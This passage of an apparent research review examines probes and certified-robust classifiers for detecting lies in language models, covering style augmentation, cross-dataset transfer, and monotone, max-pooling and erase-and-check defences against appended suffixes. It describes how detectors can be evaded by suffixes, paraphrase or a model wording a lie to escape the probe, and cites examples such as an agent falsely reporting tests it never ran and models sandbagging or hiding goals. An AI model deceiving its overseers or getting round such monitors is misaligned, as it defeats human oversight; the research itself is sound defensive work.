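Style augmentation adds answers in several styles to a probe's training data, so that stylistic cues predict the label less well and the probe relies on them less. Kumar added four styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) for the 4B and 27B models and tested the new probes on the other four styles. The probes reached mean AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983. He concludes that the larger models' fragility was entirely an artefact of narrow training data.

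His own tables contradict this. In the augmentation experiment, a new comparison probe trained without styled answers did far better than the probe in the original style test. The figures below are means over the four styles he kept out of training.

| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original style test, no styled training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Augmentation experiment, no styled training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
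| Augmentation experiment, four styles in training | 0.979 | 0.983 |

At 27B, the AUROC rose by 0.498 in total, but 0.436 of that was the gap between two unaugmented probes. Kumar attributes that gap to the layer, since the original test used layer 27 and the later experiment used layer 34. At layer 34, augmentation added 0.062 on the unseen styles and about 0.07 averaged over all eight styles.

The 4B results have a similar gap, which the paper doesn't explain. Without styled training data, the mean over all eight styles was 0.759 in the original test and 0.910 in the augmentation experiment. For the robotic style, the scores were 0.542 and 0.993. A change of layer could be the cause here too, as could a new set of sampled answers, but the paper reports neither for this model.

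The comparison also undermines the claim about model size. In the augmentation experiment, even without augmentation, the 27B probe did as well as the 4B one (0.921 and 0.916), so augmentation cannot have removed the larger model's disadvantage.

Styled data may have helped somewhat more than these subtractions suggest. Kumar selected layer 34 during the augmented training, and if styled examples influenced that choice, they helped the unaugmented probe too. An augmented probe at layer 27 would show how much the layer matters, but he doesn't report one.

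At 27B, the 0.06 gain from augmentation cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 7.9% to 1.7%, a reduction of more than three-quarters. Sarcasm remained the hardest unseen style, with scores of 0.937 for 4B and 0.932 for 27B. The styled questions came from the same pool of 1,000 as the ordinary training questions, so the probes may have been trained on some of the same questions, even where the style was new.

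### One direction or many

Kumar also tested whether a single direction in the activations captures deception. He used principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Probes restricted to the top component had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.80 across the four models. Probes using five components exceeded 0.90 on every model, and those using fifty reached at least 0.994.

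This supports a narrower conclusion than the decisive rejection of the single-direction hypothesis that he draws from it. An ordinary linear probe uses one direction, given by its weights, and such probes scored at least 0.998 on the same data. A single direction can therefore separate the classes, but it isn't the direction in which the activations vary most.

Kumar also reports that the differences between deceptive and honest activations contain no statistically significant component. His test compares the real differences with copies whose signs he randomly reverses. Reversing a difference's sign doesn't alter its size along any direction, so the copies spread out about as much as the originals. The test was therefore unlikely to find a significant component even if all the differences pointed the same way.

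Transfer between datasets is better evidence against a universal direction. These are the AUROCs for the 27B model:

| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.147 is much worse than chance. The probe trained on the factual questions had learned a feature that also separates honest from deceptive answers about contradicted beliefs, but in the opposite direction. The 4B model's role-play probe transferred much better, scoring 0.874 and 0.854 on the other two datasets.

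Part of the problem could be that each kind of deception is easiest to detect at a different layer. Kumar retrained probes at the target dataset's best layer and found no improvement on average. However, he reports an average of 0.602 for the 27B model before retraining, while the six transfer scores in the table average 0.418, so this check needs repeating.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why probes transfer well in some studies and fail to in others. It proposes that models have both general directions for truth, which apply across many subjects, and specific ones that apply to a single domain. How well a probe transfers would then depend on which kind its training data favours. In the paper's experiments, a measure of similarity between probe directions, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicted transfer with an R² of at least 0.95.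 The paper also warns that a new type of deception may escape even a broadly trained detector.

### Intent to deceive or an instruction to deceive

A probe that still works after a change of style may be detecting a sign of intent or traces of the instruction to lie. In Kumar's style tests, every deceptive answer followed the words "Deliberately give a false answer", whatever style came next. A probe that detects this instruction could therefore succeed in all eight styles without detecting deception.

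His results on failed lies support this reading. The models often answered correctly despite the instruction to lie, and the probes scored these failed lies much like successful ones. At 4B, the AUROC was 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones. At 27B, it was 1.000 and 0.998. If the probes detected false statements, the failed lies should have been much harder to tell from honest answers.

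The division between successful and failed lies is rough because a program sorted them by checking only whether the expected answer appeared in the text. For example, it counted an answer containing "World War II" as a successful lie because the expected answer was "WWII". Such errors can't explain the result, however, because the probes separated nearly everything in both groups.

Intent is harder to rule out. A model might have tried to lie and failed, or it might have ignored the instruction. One model told to lie chose the correct option in a multiple-choice question about the endocrine system, and its answer shows no obvious sign of an attempt to deceive. Kumar thinks the scores are better explained by detection of the instruction, but he accepts that an internal intention to deceive could also produce them.

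Natarajan and colleagues argue that the probes detect intent. Their main evidence is that a probe's performance depends far more on the wording of the training instructions than on the facts in the training sentences. They found the same on Llama 3.3 70B, where wording explained 71.0% of the variation. But a probe that had only learned to tell two instructions apart would also depend heavily on their wording, so this finding is compatible with either explanation.

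*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a control in which researchers followed each instruction with an inserted response that did not answer the question, so neither version could be false. Probes still separated the two instructions. A high AUROC on instruction pairs therefore does not prove that a probe detects lies, though a model told to deceive might form the intention before it says anything false.

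Other tests keep the false statement but remove the intent to deceive. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, took probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained and applied them to sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games and characters such as a medieval peasant. It also had models recite or translate deceptive lines. The probes often had high false-positive rates. Whether the peasant's answers count as false positives depends on how one labels role-play, but it is hard to describe a model as deceptive for translating someone else's lie, so probes that respond to such translations are detecting something other than intent.

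These objections apply mainly to probes whose training labels come from instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on statements that the surrounding conversation shows to be false, and tested them on falsehoods that only the model's own state could reveal. On politically motivated falsehoods, all four of their probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. In distinguishing false from honest denials of a hidden goal, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models tested. They did poorly on a model trained to underperform at mathematics (0.63). Where the probes succeeded, they probably did not do so by recognising an instruction, because the difference between the false and honest cases lay in what each model had learned in training.

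### Three ways to look for features that transfer

Three papers from 2026 try to find deception features that work outside the data that produced them. The papers give some idea of which features depend on the wording of an answer, though they don't test adversarial suffixes.

Natarajan and colleagues changed the instructions in the training pairs. They wrote 57 pairs, 16 of which described specific kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and telling a white lie. On ten datasets, the probe trained with the standard instructions averaged 0.689, and the best single replacement, chosen on held-out examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best deception-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but those picks were based on the test results.

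To check how much of the larger gain was luck, researchers chose a probe using half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, versus about 6% by chance. In a separate test on artificial examples of each kind of deception, the probe matched to that kind beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, but not reliably.

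In one example, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked about software problems with the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies did not flag it. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react to a departure from what the role requires.

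In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) kept the training data fixed and restricted which parts of the activations the probe could use. They trained the probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on insider trading and sandbagging. They divided the activations into 100 principal components and searched for a small set that transferred well.

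| Probe | Reporting insider trades | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen using labels from the test setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test setting itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search with test labels needed only 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the setting. It fitted the probe's weights on role-play data alone, so the role-play activations contained features that transfer, but ordinary training relied on other features. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the components the role-play probe weighted most heavily, transfer was no better than with all the activations.

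Components were chosen without test labels by showing a language model the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each one. The language model described the contrast between the examples and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. This closed 78% of the gap to the search with test labels on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. Transfer to a third setting, in which the model being tested for deception denies insider trading when questioned, was good from the start (0.874), so that setting was a weak test of the method. All the results come from a single model and one training dataset.

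In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built directions in activation space without using labelled lies. A persona direction is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The knowledge direction uses 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about private, unrecorded details of real places. The researchers insert the same denial of knowledge after every question. The replies are therefore worded identically, but the denial is false only when the model knows the answer.

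On Llama 3.3 70B, the main persona direction transferred across datasets better than probes trained on a single dataset, with an average AUROC of 0.916 compared with 0.732. It did worse than such probes on Qwen 2.5 72B (0.453 compared with 0.559).

Al Zami and colleagues then tested lies and honest answers with the same text. On Llama, all 190 replies read "I do not know the answer," but 78 of them were lies because the model did know it. The replies follow different questions, so even an arbitrary direction can pick up differences in topic, which makes 0.5 the wrong baseline. The researchers therefore scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies. The table gives the score that only 2.5% of those directions exceeded.

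| Model | Knowledge direction | Best main persona direction | Level exceeded by 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

When the wording was held constant, the persona directions lost most of their advantage over random ones, except on Mistral. One persona direction, designed to catch false denials of knowledge, had flagged 88% of Llama's lies in the full dataset but also 95% of its honest denials, because it was mostly detecting the words "I do not know".

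The knowledge direction scored clearly above the random level on two models and narrowly above it on Qwen. Gemma's test is too small to be conclusive, since it had only 34 lies and matched only the opening sentence of each reply. The lies and honest denials were still answers to different questions, so the direction may be detecting either knowledge or some difference between the questions. On Llama, a supervised probe trained on instruction pairs did about as well as the knowledge direction (0.779).

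The three approaches are easier to compare side by side, though their scores come from different models and datasets.

| | Natarajan and colleagues | Yoo and Skapars | Al Zami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they change | Training instructions | Components available to the probe | How they find the direction |
| Test labels needed for the best result | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUROC before and after, without choosing on test labels | 0.689 to 0.721 | 0.706 to 0.881 and 0.606 to 0.662 | 0.732 to 0.916 on Llama |
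| Lies and honest answers with identical wording | Not tested | Not tested | Tested on three models, partly on a fourth |

The comparison slightly favors the persona direction, because Al Zami and colleagues designed some of its roles after seeing an earlier version fail on one of the datasets. Detectors that ranked answers well also still missed many lies. With thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of their six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on average on any model.

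### Style shifts are not suffixes

Kumar's style instructions make the model write a different answer, whereas a suffix on a finished answer leaves the original words in place.

A probe can be robust to unseen writing styles but not to suffixes, or the reverse. Kumar's augmented probes handle unseen styles well, but they read only the last token, so an added closing line could mislead them by changing which token that is. If a probe on a left-to-right model reads only up to the recorded end of the answer, a suffix doesn't affect it, but it may fail when the model writes in an unseen style, such as a pirate's.

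In the notation of Ilyas and colleagues, the two tests allow different sets of changed versions *x′*, and a feature's worst case over one set cannot be inferred from its worst case over the other. Developers could add answers with suffixes to the training data, as Kumar added styles, and this might well improve average performance on similar suffixes. But whether a feature is robustly useful depends on the most damaging suffix that the threat model allows, which a sample of suffixes may not include.

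## Classifiers built so that added text cannot hide a lie

A classifier is robust by construction if its robustness to a stated set of changes follows from its design. A proof of that robustness can cover every suffix that a threat model allows, while a test covers only the suffixes sampled.

Two classifier designs are provably robust to added text. Adding to a monotone classifier's input can never lower its score. Erase-and-check cuts tokens off the end of a text one at a time and tests every shortened version. Researchers developed monotone classifiers to detect spam and malware, and erase-and-check to detect harmful requests to chatbots, so using either to detect lies requires further argument.

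### The argument for monotone classifiers

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) relies on two asymmetries. Malware writers want their programs to look harmless, but writers of harmless programs have little reason to make them look malicious. Many changes are also easy in only one direction. For example, anyone can add an unused function to a program, but removing a function that malware needs may break it. Both asymmetries apply to hidden lies if the attacker can only append text.

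Some classifiers represent each input as a list of numerical features. For two inputs *x* and *x′*, *x* ≤ *x′* means that no feature is lower in *x′* than in *x*. A classifier *f* is monotone if *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*) whenever *x* ≤ *x′*.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, use this property to prove robustness. Let φ(*P*) be the features of a program *P*, and let τ be the threshold. They call *f* robust if the following holds whenever the attacker's permitted changes can turn *P* into *P′*:

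*f*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ implies *f*(φ(*P′*)) ≥ τ

Under this definition, a flagged program stays flagged regardless of the number of changes. The definition allows changes that cause a harmless program to be flagged.

Their Proposition 1 has two premises:

- No permitted change lowers any feature.
- The score never falls when features rise.

If an attacker turns *P* into *P′*, then φ(*P*) ≤ φ(*P′*) by the premise about features, so *f*(φ(*P*)) ≤ *f*(φ(*P′*)) by the premise about the score. A score that started at or above τ therefore stays at or above τ.

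Suppose a classifier gives an agent's report 3 points for each claim that the tool log contradicts and 1 point for each hedge, and flags reports with at least 3 points. A report with one contradicted claim and no hedges scores 3, so it is flagged. Adding a polite closing without hedges leaves the score at 3, and adding a closing with one hedge raises it to 4. Added text cannot lower either count, so no suffix can stop the classifier from flagging the report.

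The argument fails if the classifier uses the proportion of words that are hedges, because a suffix can lower it. Gimenez and colleagues warn against using histograms in malware detection for the same reason. An attacker may be unable to remove a string from a program, but adding other strings reduces the proportion of the program made up of each byte value in the original string.

### Why the converse is not a recipe

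Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse (Proposition 2), that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. A single new feature, *g*, is enough to show why. It equals 1 for inputs that the detector flags and 0 for all others. Permitted changes cannot lower *g*, because a flagged input stays flagged. A classifier that outputs *g* is therefore monotone and gives the same verdicts as the original detector.

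Their proof ranks inputs by score instead of by verdict, which requires more than their definition provides. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector can be robust even if an addition lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.8. Herzog and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that robustness requires a score that never falls, and they later describe this property as stronger than robustness needs.

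The converse characterises robust detectors, but it gives no method for building a good one, because *g* comes from a robust detector that already exists. It also covers useless detectors, such as one that flags everything, which is robust and has a *g* that is always 1.

Gimenez and colleagues train a linear layer on examples of attacks to find features that an attacker cannot lower. For example, if an attacker can swap one system call for an equivalent one, the count of either call can fall but their sum cannot, so the layer can learn to add the two counts. With this layer and a monotone network on top, their detector resisted attack on 96.0% of malware samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. Its AUROC was also slightly higher (93.0% compared with 91.6%). The guarantee holds only if the training examples include the effect of every change the attacker can make.

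Their other tests show what happens when one of the premises is missing. They ran eight attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught, using two sets of features. One set has 40 features, chosen by experts, that are difficult for an attacker to lower. The other, EMBER, has thousands of features, many of which an attacker can lower.

| Detector | Features | AUROC | Samples that resisted every attack |
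|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Chosen by experts | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone network | Chosen by experts | 69.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |

On EMBER, the monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one, so a monotone score gives no protection if the attacker can lower the feature values. On the experts' features, both networks resisted every attack, but only the monotone network has a proof that covers other attacks of the same kind. Obtaining that proof lowered AUROC by about 21 points. Gimenez and colleagues prefer a random forest on the experts' features, which has an AUROC of 94.6% and resists attack on 98.5% of samples, even though it has no guarantee.

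### Non-negative networks

The simplest monotone text classifier is a word count with no negative weights, the ones that padded spam exploits. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained models without them. Such a model flags an input when

*w*·*x* ≥ |*b*|

where the features *x* and weights *w* are never negative and *b* is a negative constant. Training pushes the weights of legitimate words towards zero, so these words affect where the model sets *b* but have almost no effect on the score of a new message. With this restriction, attackers who could only add content evaded spam detection 0% of the time and malware detection almost never.

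Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, explains that an ordinary network can learn to flag an app if features A and B are present and C is absent, so an attacker only has to add C to avoid detection. A network with non-negative weights cannot learn a rule that depends on a feature being absent.

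He tested the restriction on about 129,000 Android apps. Attackers got 96.7% of malware samples past his ordinary network and none past the restricted one. Both networks missed 6.29% of unaltered malware, and the restriction raised the false-positive rate from 0.21% to 0.75%. Another defence, distillation, stopped most attacks made directly on it, but only by hiding the gradients that those attacks used. Of the samples altered to fool the ordinary network, 95.3% also fooled the distilled one.

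*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to the log of a running program. New lines in the log can only raise the estimated probability of malware, so harmless-looking later activity cannot hide what came before. Adding such activity to the log closely resembles adding text after an answer.

### The cost of security

The loss in Kouzemtchenko's experiment is unusually small. Incer and colleagues used more than a million Windows programs, described by yes-or-no features such as whether a program imports a particular library. They dropped features that an attacker could easily switch both on and off, which left about half of the original 200,000 features.

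They reversed some features to make them usable. An attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but cannot easily obtain one, so they set the feature to 1 when the signature is missing. A deception classifier could likewise use a feature that equals 1 when no entry in the tool log supports an agent's claim, since text appended to the agent's report cannot create a log entry.

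On average over five test periods, an ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotone classifier detected 61.9% at 1.0%. The loss of about 13 percentage points, which Incer and colleagues call the cost of security, is roughly one in six of the ordinary classifier's detections. Part of it may come from the dropped features rather than the monotone constraint, since the comparison changed both.

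They recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either classifier flagged it. With stricter thresholds to keep false positives at about 1%, the pair detected 73% of malware. The monotone classifier detected 56%, and no permitted change could hide those programs. An attacker could still hide the other 17%, which only the second classifier detected. A company could pair an accurate deception probe with a monotone one in the same way, so that a suffix could defeat only the accurate probe.

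A monotone classifier must lose some accuracy when honest inputs contain everything that dishonest ones contain. If the classifier records only which words are present and flags "The capital is Sydney," it must also flag "Many people think the capital is Sydney, but it is Canberra," because the longer answer contains every word of the shorter one.

### Maximum pooling in MalSets

Herzog and colleagues wanted a monotone detector that loses less accuracy. Their detector, MalSets, treats an Android app as a set of text strings, such as the names of permissions and functions. A text encoder followed by a small network converts each string into 200 numbers, called channels. MalSets takes the maximum of each channel over all strings, and a final layer sums these maxima with positive weights.

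The proof has four premises:

- The attacker only adds strings.
- MalSets processes each string separately, so an added string doesn't change the channels of the others.
- The maximum of a set of numbers cannot fall when the set grows.
- The final layer's score cannot fall when a channel's maximum rises.

Together they imply that the malware score cannot fall, no matter how many strings the attacker adds.

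Maximum pooling alone does not stop added text from lowering the score, because the final layer can have negative weights. Suppose an app's maxima on two channels are 0.9 and 0.4. If the final layer computes 2 × 0.9 + 0.4, the score is 2.2. Adding a string whose maxima are 0.2 and 0.7 raises the second maximum to 0.7 and the score to 2.5. If the final layer instead gives the second channel a weight of −3, the original score is 0.6, and the same string lowers it to −0.3.

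Herzog and colleagues tested their detectors on Hypercube, a dataset of 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for the last 30 months. Attackers could insert up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps into each malware sample. The five attacks ranged from choosing fragments at random to choosing them with full knowledge of the detector. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that is flagged). It also gives the share of detected malware that two of the attacks could hide.

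| Detector | F1 without attack | Hidden by random fragments | Hidden with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 37.5 | 49.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary network, non-negative output layer only | 17.5 | 51.3% | 100% |
| Ordinary network, all weights non-negative | 13.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Maximum pooling, unrestricted final layer | 48.1 | 46.9% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 0% |
| MalSets with sums instead of maxima | 36.3 | 0% | 0% |

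None of the five attacks hid any malware that MalSets had detected. The proof already implies this result, so the test mainly checks that the software matches the proof. The test does not measure how much malware MalSets missed before the attack, though those misses lower its F1 score.

Fleshman and colleagues suggest that a network is protected if the inputs and weights of its final layer are non-negative. The table's second row shows that this isn't enough, because added features can lower the values that earlier layers pass on. Making every weight non-negative solves the problem but reduces F1 to 13.1. MalSets avoids most of that loss because the network before the pooling step can use negative weights.

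Replacing the unrestricted final layer with a monotone one lowered F1 from 48.1 to 38.4. MalSets had the highest F1 when the attacker altered every malware sample, but without an attack, two of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison scored higher (43.6 and 39.6). Herzog and colleagues describe the performance of MalSets as state of the art.

Sums also worked in place of maxima because the channels are never negative, so adding a string cannot lower a sum. But many weak signals can add up to a large total, which may explain why F1 was about two points lower with sums.

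### Maximum pooling for lies

A similar argument applies to an activation probe that scores every token of an answer and keeps the highest score. Suppose the answer *A* has *n* tokens with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and someone adds a suffix *B* of *m* tokens. The premises are:

- The suffix comes after the finished answer and leaves the answer's tokens as they were.
- The model works from left to right, so the suffix cannot change the activations at those tokens.
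- The probe calculates each token's score from that token's activation alone.
- The overall score is the maximum over all tokens, and the threshold stays fixed.

The new score is then

max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *s*ₙ₊₁, …, *s*ₙ₊ₘ) = max(score of *A*, highest score in *B*) ≥ score of *A*

The score of the answer with the suffix is the larger of the two parts' scores, so adding the suffix cannot lower the answer's score. The classifier scores the tokens of *B* in their position after *A*.

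If an answer has three tokens with scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, adding a two-token suffix with scores of 0.1 and 0.3 lowers the mean score from 0.50 to 0.38 but leaves the maximum at 0.9.

This result has been derived but not tested. The published tests of deception probes discussed so far did not check it on lies with added text.

MalSets has to process every string separately because its attacker can add strings anywhere. A probe on a left-to-right model doesn't need full separation. It only requires that the suffix not affect the answer, and influence in the other direction is allowed. But the guarantee covers only text added at the end.

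The most similar design that has been tested detects hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) converts each token's activation into several non-negative features, takes the maximum of each feature over the answer, and combines the maxima with a linear layer. This lets the detector combine evidence from different tokens. One feature might respond to a specific claim, and another to a sign elsewhere in the answer that the model doubts it. The published design doesn't require the linear layer's weights to be positive, so a suffix could lower the detector's score. With that requirement, the derivation would also apply to this detector.

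Maximum pooling tends to produce more false alarms on long answers, because a single high-scoring token is enough to flag the whole answer. Suppose each token of an honest answer has an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold. The probe would then flag about 10% of 100-token answers (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and 63% of 1,000-token answers. Keeping false alarms on the longer answers to 1% would require a threshold that only one token in 100,000 exceeds. The real increase would probably be smaller, because neighbouring tokens don't have independent scores. A developer would still need to set the threshold using answers of realistic length.

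If the developer has recorded where the answer ends, the probe can ignore the suffix and none of this is needed. Maximum pooling is more useful when the end of the original answer is unknown, or when the model itself follows a lie with a long, harmless closing.

### Erase-and-check

Maximum pooling requires a left-to-right model and access to its activations. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, propose erase-and-check, which works with any text classifier. They call the underlying classifier the safety filter.

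The user of the method chooses a maximum number of tokens to erase, *d*. The method runs the filter on the full text, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each erasure, until it has erased *d* tokens. It flags the text if the filter flags any version.

To prove this, suppose the filter flags a text *P*, and an attacker appends a suffix of *k* tokens, where *k* is at most *d*. After erasing *k* tokens, the procedure is left with exactly *P*. The filter flags *P*, so the procedure flags the text with the suffix, whatever tokens the suffix contains.

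In this example, the suffix has three tokens (counting each word as one token) and *d* is 3. The filter detects the lie in the original answer but misses it when the suffix is added.

| Tokens erased | Text that the filter receives | Filter's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The capital is Sydney. Hope that helps | Honest |
| 1 | The capital is Sydney. Hope that | Honest |
| 2 | The capital is Sydney. Hope | Honest |
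| 3 | The capital is Sydney. | Dishonest |

Erase-and-check flags the answer because of the last row. If *d* were 2, the procedure would never test the original answer, and the guarantee would not apply.

Kumar and colleagues used the method to detect harmful requests, not lies. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter and *d* set to 20, erase-and-check was guaranteed to detect 92% of harmful requests, whatever suffix of up to 20 tokens was added. It also correctly classified 97% of safe requests. With a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small text classifier, the figures were 100% and 98%.

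Kumar and colleagues got the 92% by measuring the filter's recall on unaltered requests, without running attacks. The proof shows that the certified detection rate is at least as high as this recall. The 97% for safe requests is an ordinary test result, also on unaltered requests, with no guarantee.

Each additional check can flag a safe text by mistake. With *d* = 20, a safe request gets through only if the filter passes all 21 versions of it. If the filter had an independent 1% chance of error on each version, the procedure would flag 19% of safe requests. In practice the errors aren't independent, and Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened safe requests so that it would learn to pass them.

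Honest answers may be harder to shorten safely than harmless requests. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model replies, "Sydney is the capital of New South Wales; Canberra is the national capital." Erasing enough of the ending leaves "Sydney is the capital", which looks like a lie. A good deception filter should flag the shortened answer, and erase-and-check would then flag the honest original.

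The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. A suffix of up to 20 tokens requires 21 checks. If the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token text, the procedure needs more than 2,000 checks. If the 20 tokens can be scattered through the text, it needs more than 10²². Kumar and colleagues therefore tested faster versions that check only some of the shortened texts. One version detected more than 90% of attacked requests with 30% of the checks, but it lacks the guarantee.

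The guarantee covers only texts that the filter flags on its own, and erase-and-check may flag others. Suppose *d* is 3, and the procedure flags an answer only because the filter flags the version with the last three tokens erased. If someone appends one more token, the procedure would have to erase four tokens to reach that version, so it might now pass the answer. Erasing all the way back to the first token avoids this problem. The procedure then still checks every version it checked before the addition, so its verdict is monotone, meaning that appended tokens cannot make it pass an answer it had flagged.

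This unlimited form takes little compute for a probe on a left-to-right model. The activation at each token is the same as if the text ended there, so scoring every token with a last-token probe checks every shortened version in one pass. Taking the highest score gives the maximum-pooled probe derived above. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reported that such probes lost up to 0.10 AUROC on statements about truthfulness. Developers might reduce this loss by training the probe on shortened answers, which could teach it to pass honest answers that are still incomplete.

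### Certified text classification in 2025 and 2026

Recent research on certified text classification mostly uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes tokens at random to make these copies. If an attacker adds a few tokens, many copies will lose all the added tokens and look like randomly shortened copies of the original text, so the vote cannot change much.

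Let *p* be the share of votes for the correct class on the original text, *q* the fixed probability of deleting each token, and *k* the number of added tokens. The probability of deleting all the added tokens is *qᵏ*, so the correct class gets at least *qᵏp* of the votes on the changed text. With two classes, it still wins if *qᵏp* is more than one half. If *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.98, the correct class is guaranteed to win with up to six added tokens (0.9⁶ × 0.98 = 0.52).

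If *p* stayed at 0.98, a guarantee for 20 added tokens would require deleting about 97% of the text, leaving only about three tokens of a 100-token answer. That may be enough to recognise spam, but rarely to tell whether an answer contradicts what the model believes. Smoothing is therefore less suitable for long suffixes than erase-and-check, which needs to remove only the added text. But the smoothing certificate also covers insertions, deletions and substitutions anywhere in the text, and it protects both verdicts instead of only the flagged ones.

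Huang and colleagues improve on a fixed deletion rate by deleting a larger share of tokens from longer texts, which can lose more and still be recognisable. They tested this on restaurant and film reviews, spam, and news from unreliable sources. Their certificates covered over 50% more edits on average than those of earlier methods, while ordinary accuracy fell by no more than 2%. Certifying one text took thousands of runs of the classifier. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

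They also report that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The number of possible texts grows very quickly with each edit, so this increase is smaller than it sounds. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, allowing one more substitution multiplies the number by roughly one million to ten million. The increase therefore corresponds to about five more edits, far fewer than the number of tokens in a long closing paragraph.

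*CluCERT* (2025) smooths the classifier by masking some words and replacing them with words of similar meaning. It is designed to defend against attacks that change a few words rather than append a passage.

Researchers have also tried to prove that existing classifiers are safe. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined three classifiers for toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The paper defines box-shaped regions meant to represent harmful content and checks mathematically whether a classifier flags every point in each region. All three classifiers failed for every type of box tested. This shows that ordinary training did not give these classifiers the guarantee the researchers were looking for. It doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed, because a missed point may not correspond to any text that a person could write.

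## What a guarantee by construction leaves open

A classifier described as "robust to suffixes by construction" is robust only if the premises of the proof hold. The proofs for maximum pooling and erase-and-check are correct, so if a suffix hides a lie that the classifier had caught, one of the premises was false in practice. Even when every premise holds, the guarantee may cover fewer lies than a user expects, and the classifier may raise many false alarms.

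### When the attacker does more than append

Both proofs assume that the attacker leaves the original answer intact. Suppose an agent reports, "I ran all the tests myself", when it ran none, and a maximum-pooled probe with a threshold of 0.5 gives its highest score, 0.9, to "myself". If an attacker deletes that word, the report is still false, but the remaining tokens might all score below 0.5.

Rewriting can change the activation at every token. If "The capital is Sydney" becomes "Australia's seat of government is in Sydney", the input no longer contains the answer used in the proof, so that answer's score is no longer a lower bound on the new score. Changing the user's prompt has a similar effect, because the prompt comes before the answer.

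Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove or disguise parts of a program but leave such attacks out of scope. They say their monotone detector, MalSets, is robust to the removal of harmless features, but removing a feature that sets one of the maxima can lower the score. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the original request to future work.

The defender's best reply is that nobody claimed protection against these changes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) agree that an attack must stay within the defence's stated threat model. A successful paraphrase would show that a suffix guarantee has limited use, but it would not refute the guarantee.

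This reply is convincing if the service limits people to appending, for example by storing each answer as the model writes it and allowing later software only to add to the record. It is less convincing when the model is trying to deceive, because the model chooses every word of the lie. The proof covers any text the model appends to a lie the probe would flag, but the model could word the lie so that the probe doesn't flag it.

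The threat model can also go out of date. Gimenez and colleagues say that their certificate assumes a risk analysis that keeps up with what attackers can do. If a chat service adds a button for editing stored replies, attackers can edit existing text as well as append to it, and the guarantee no longer holds even though the classifier hasn't changed.

### Lies that the classifier never caught

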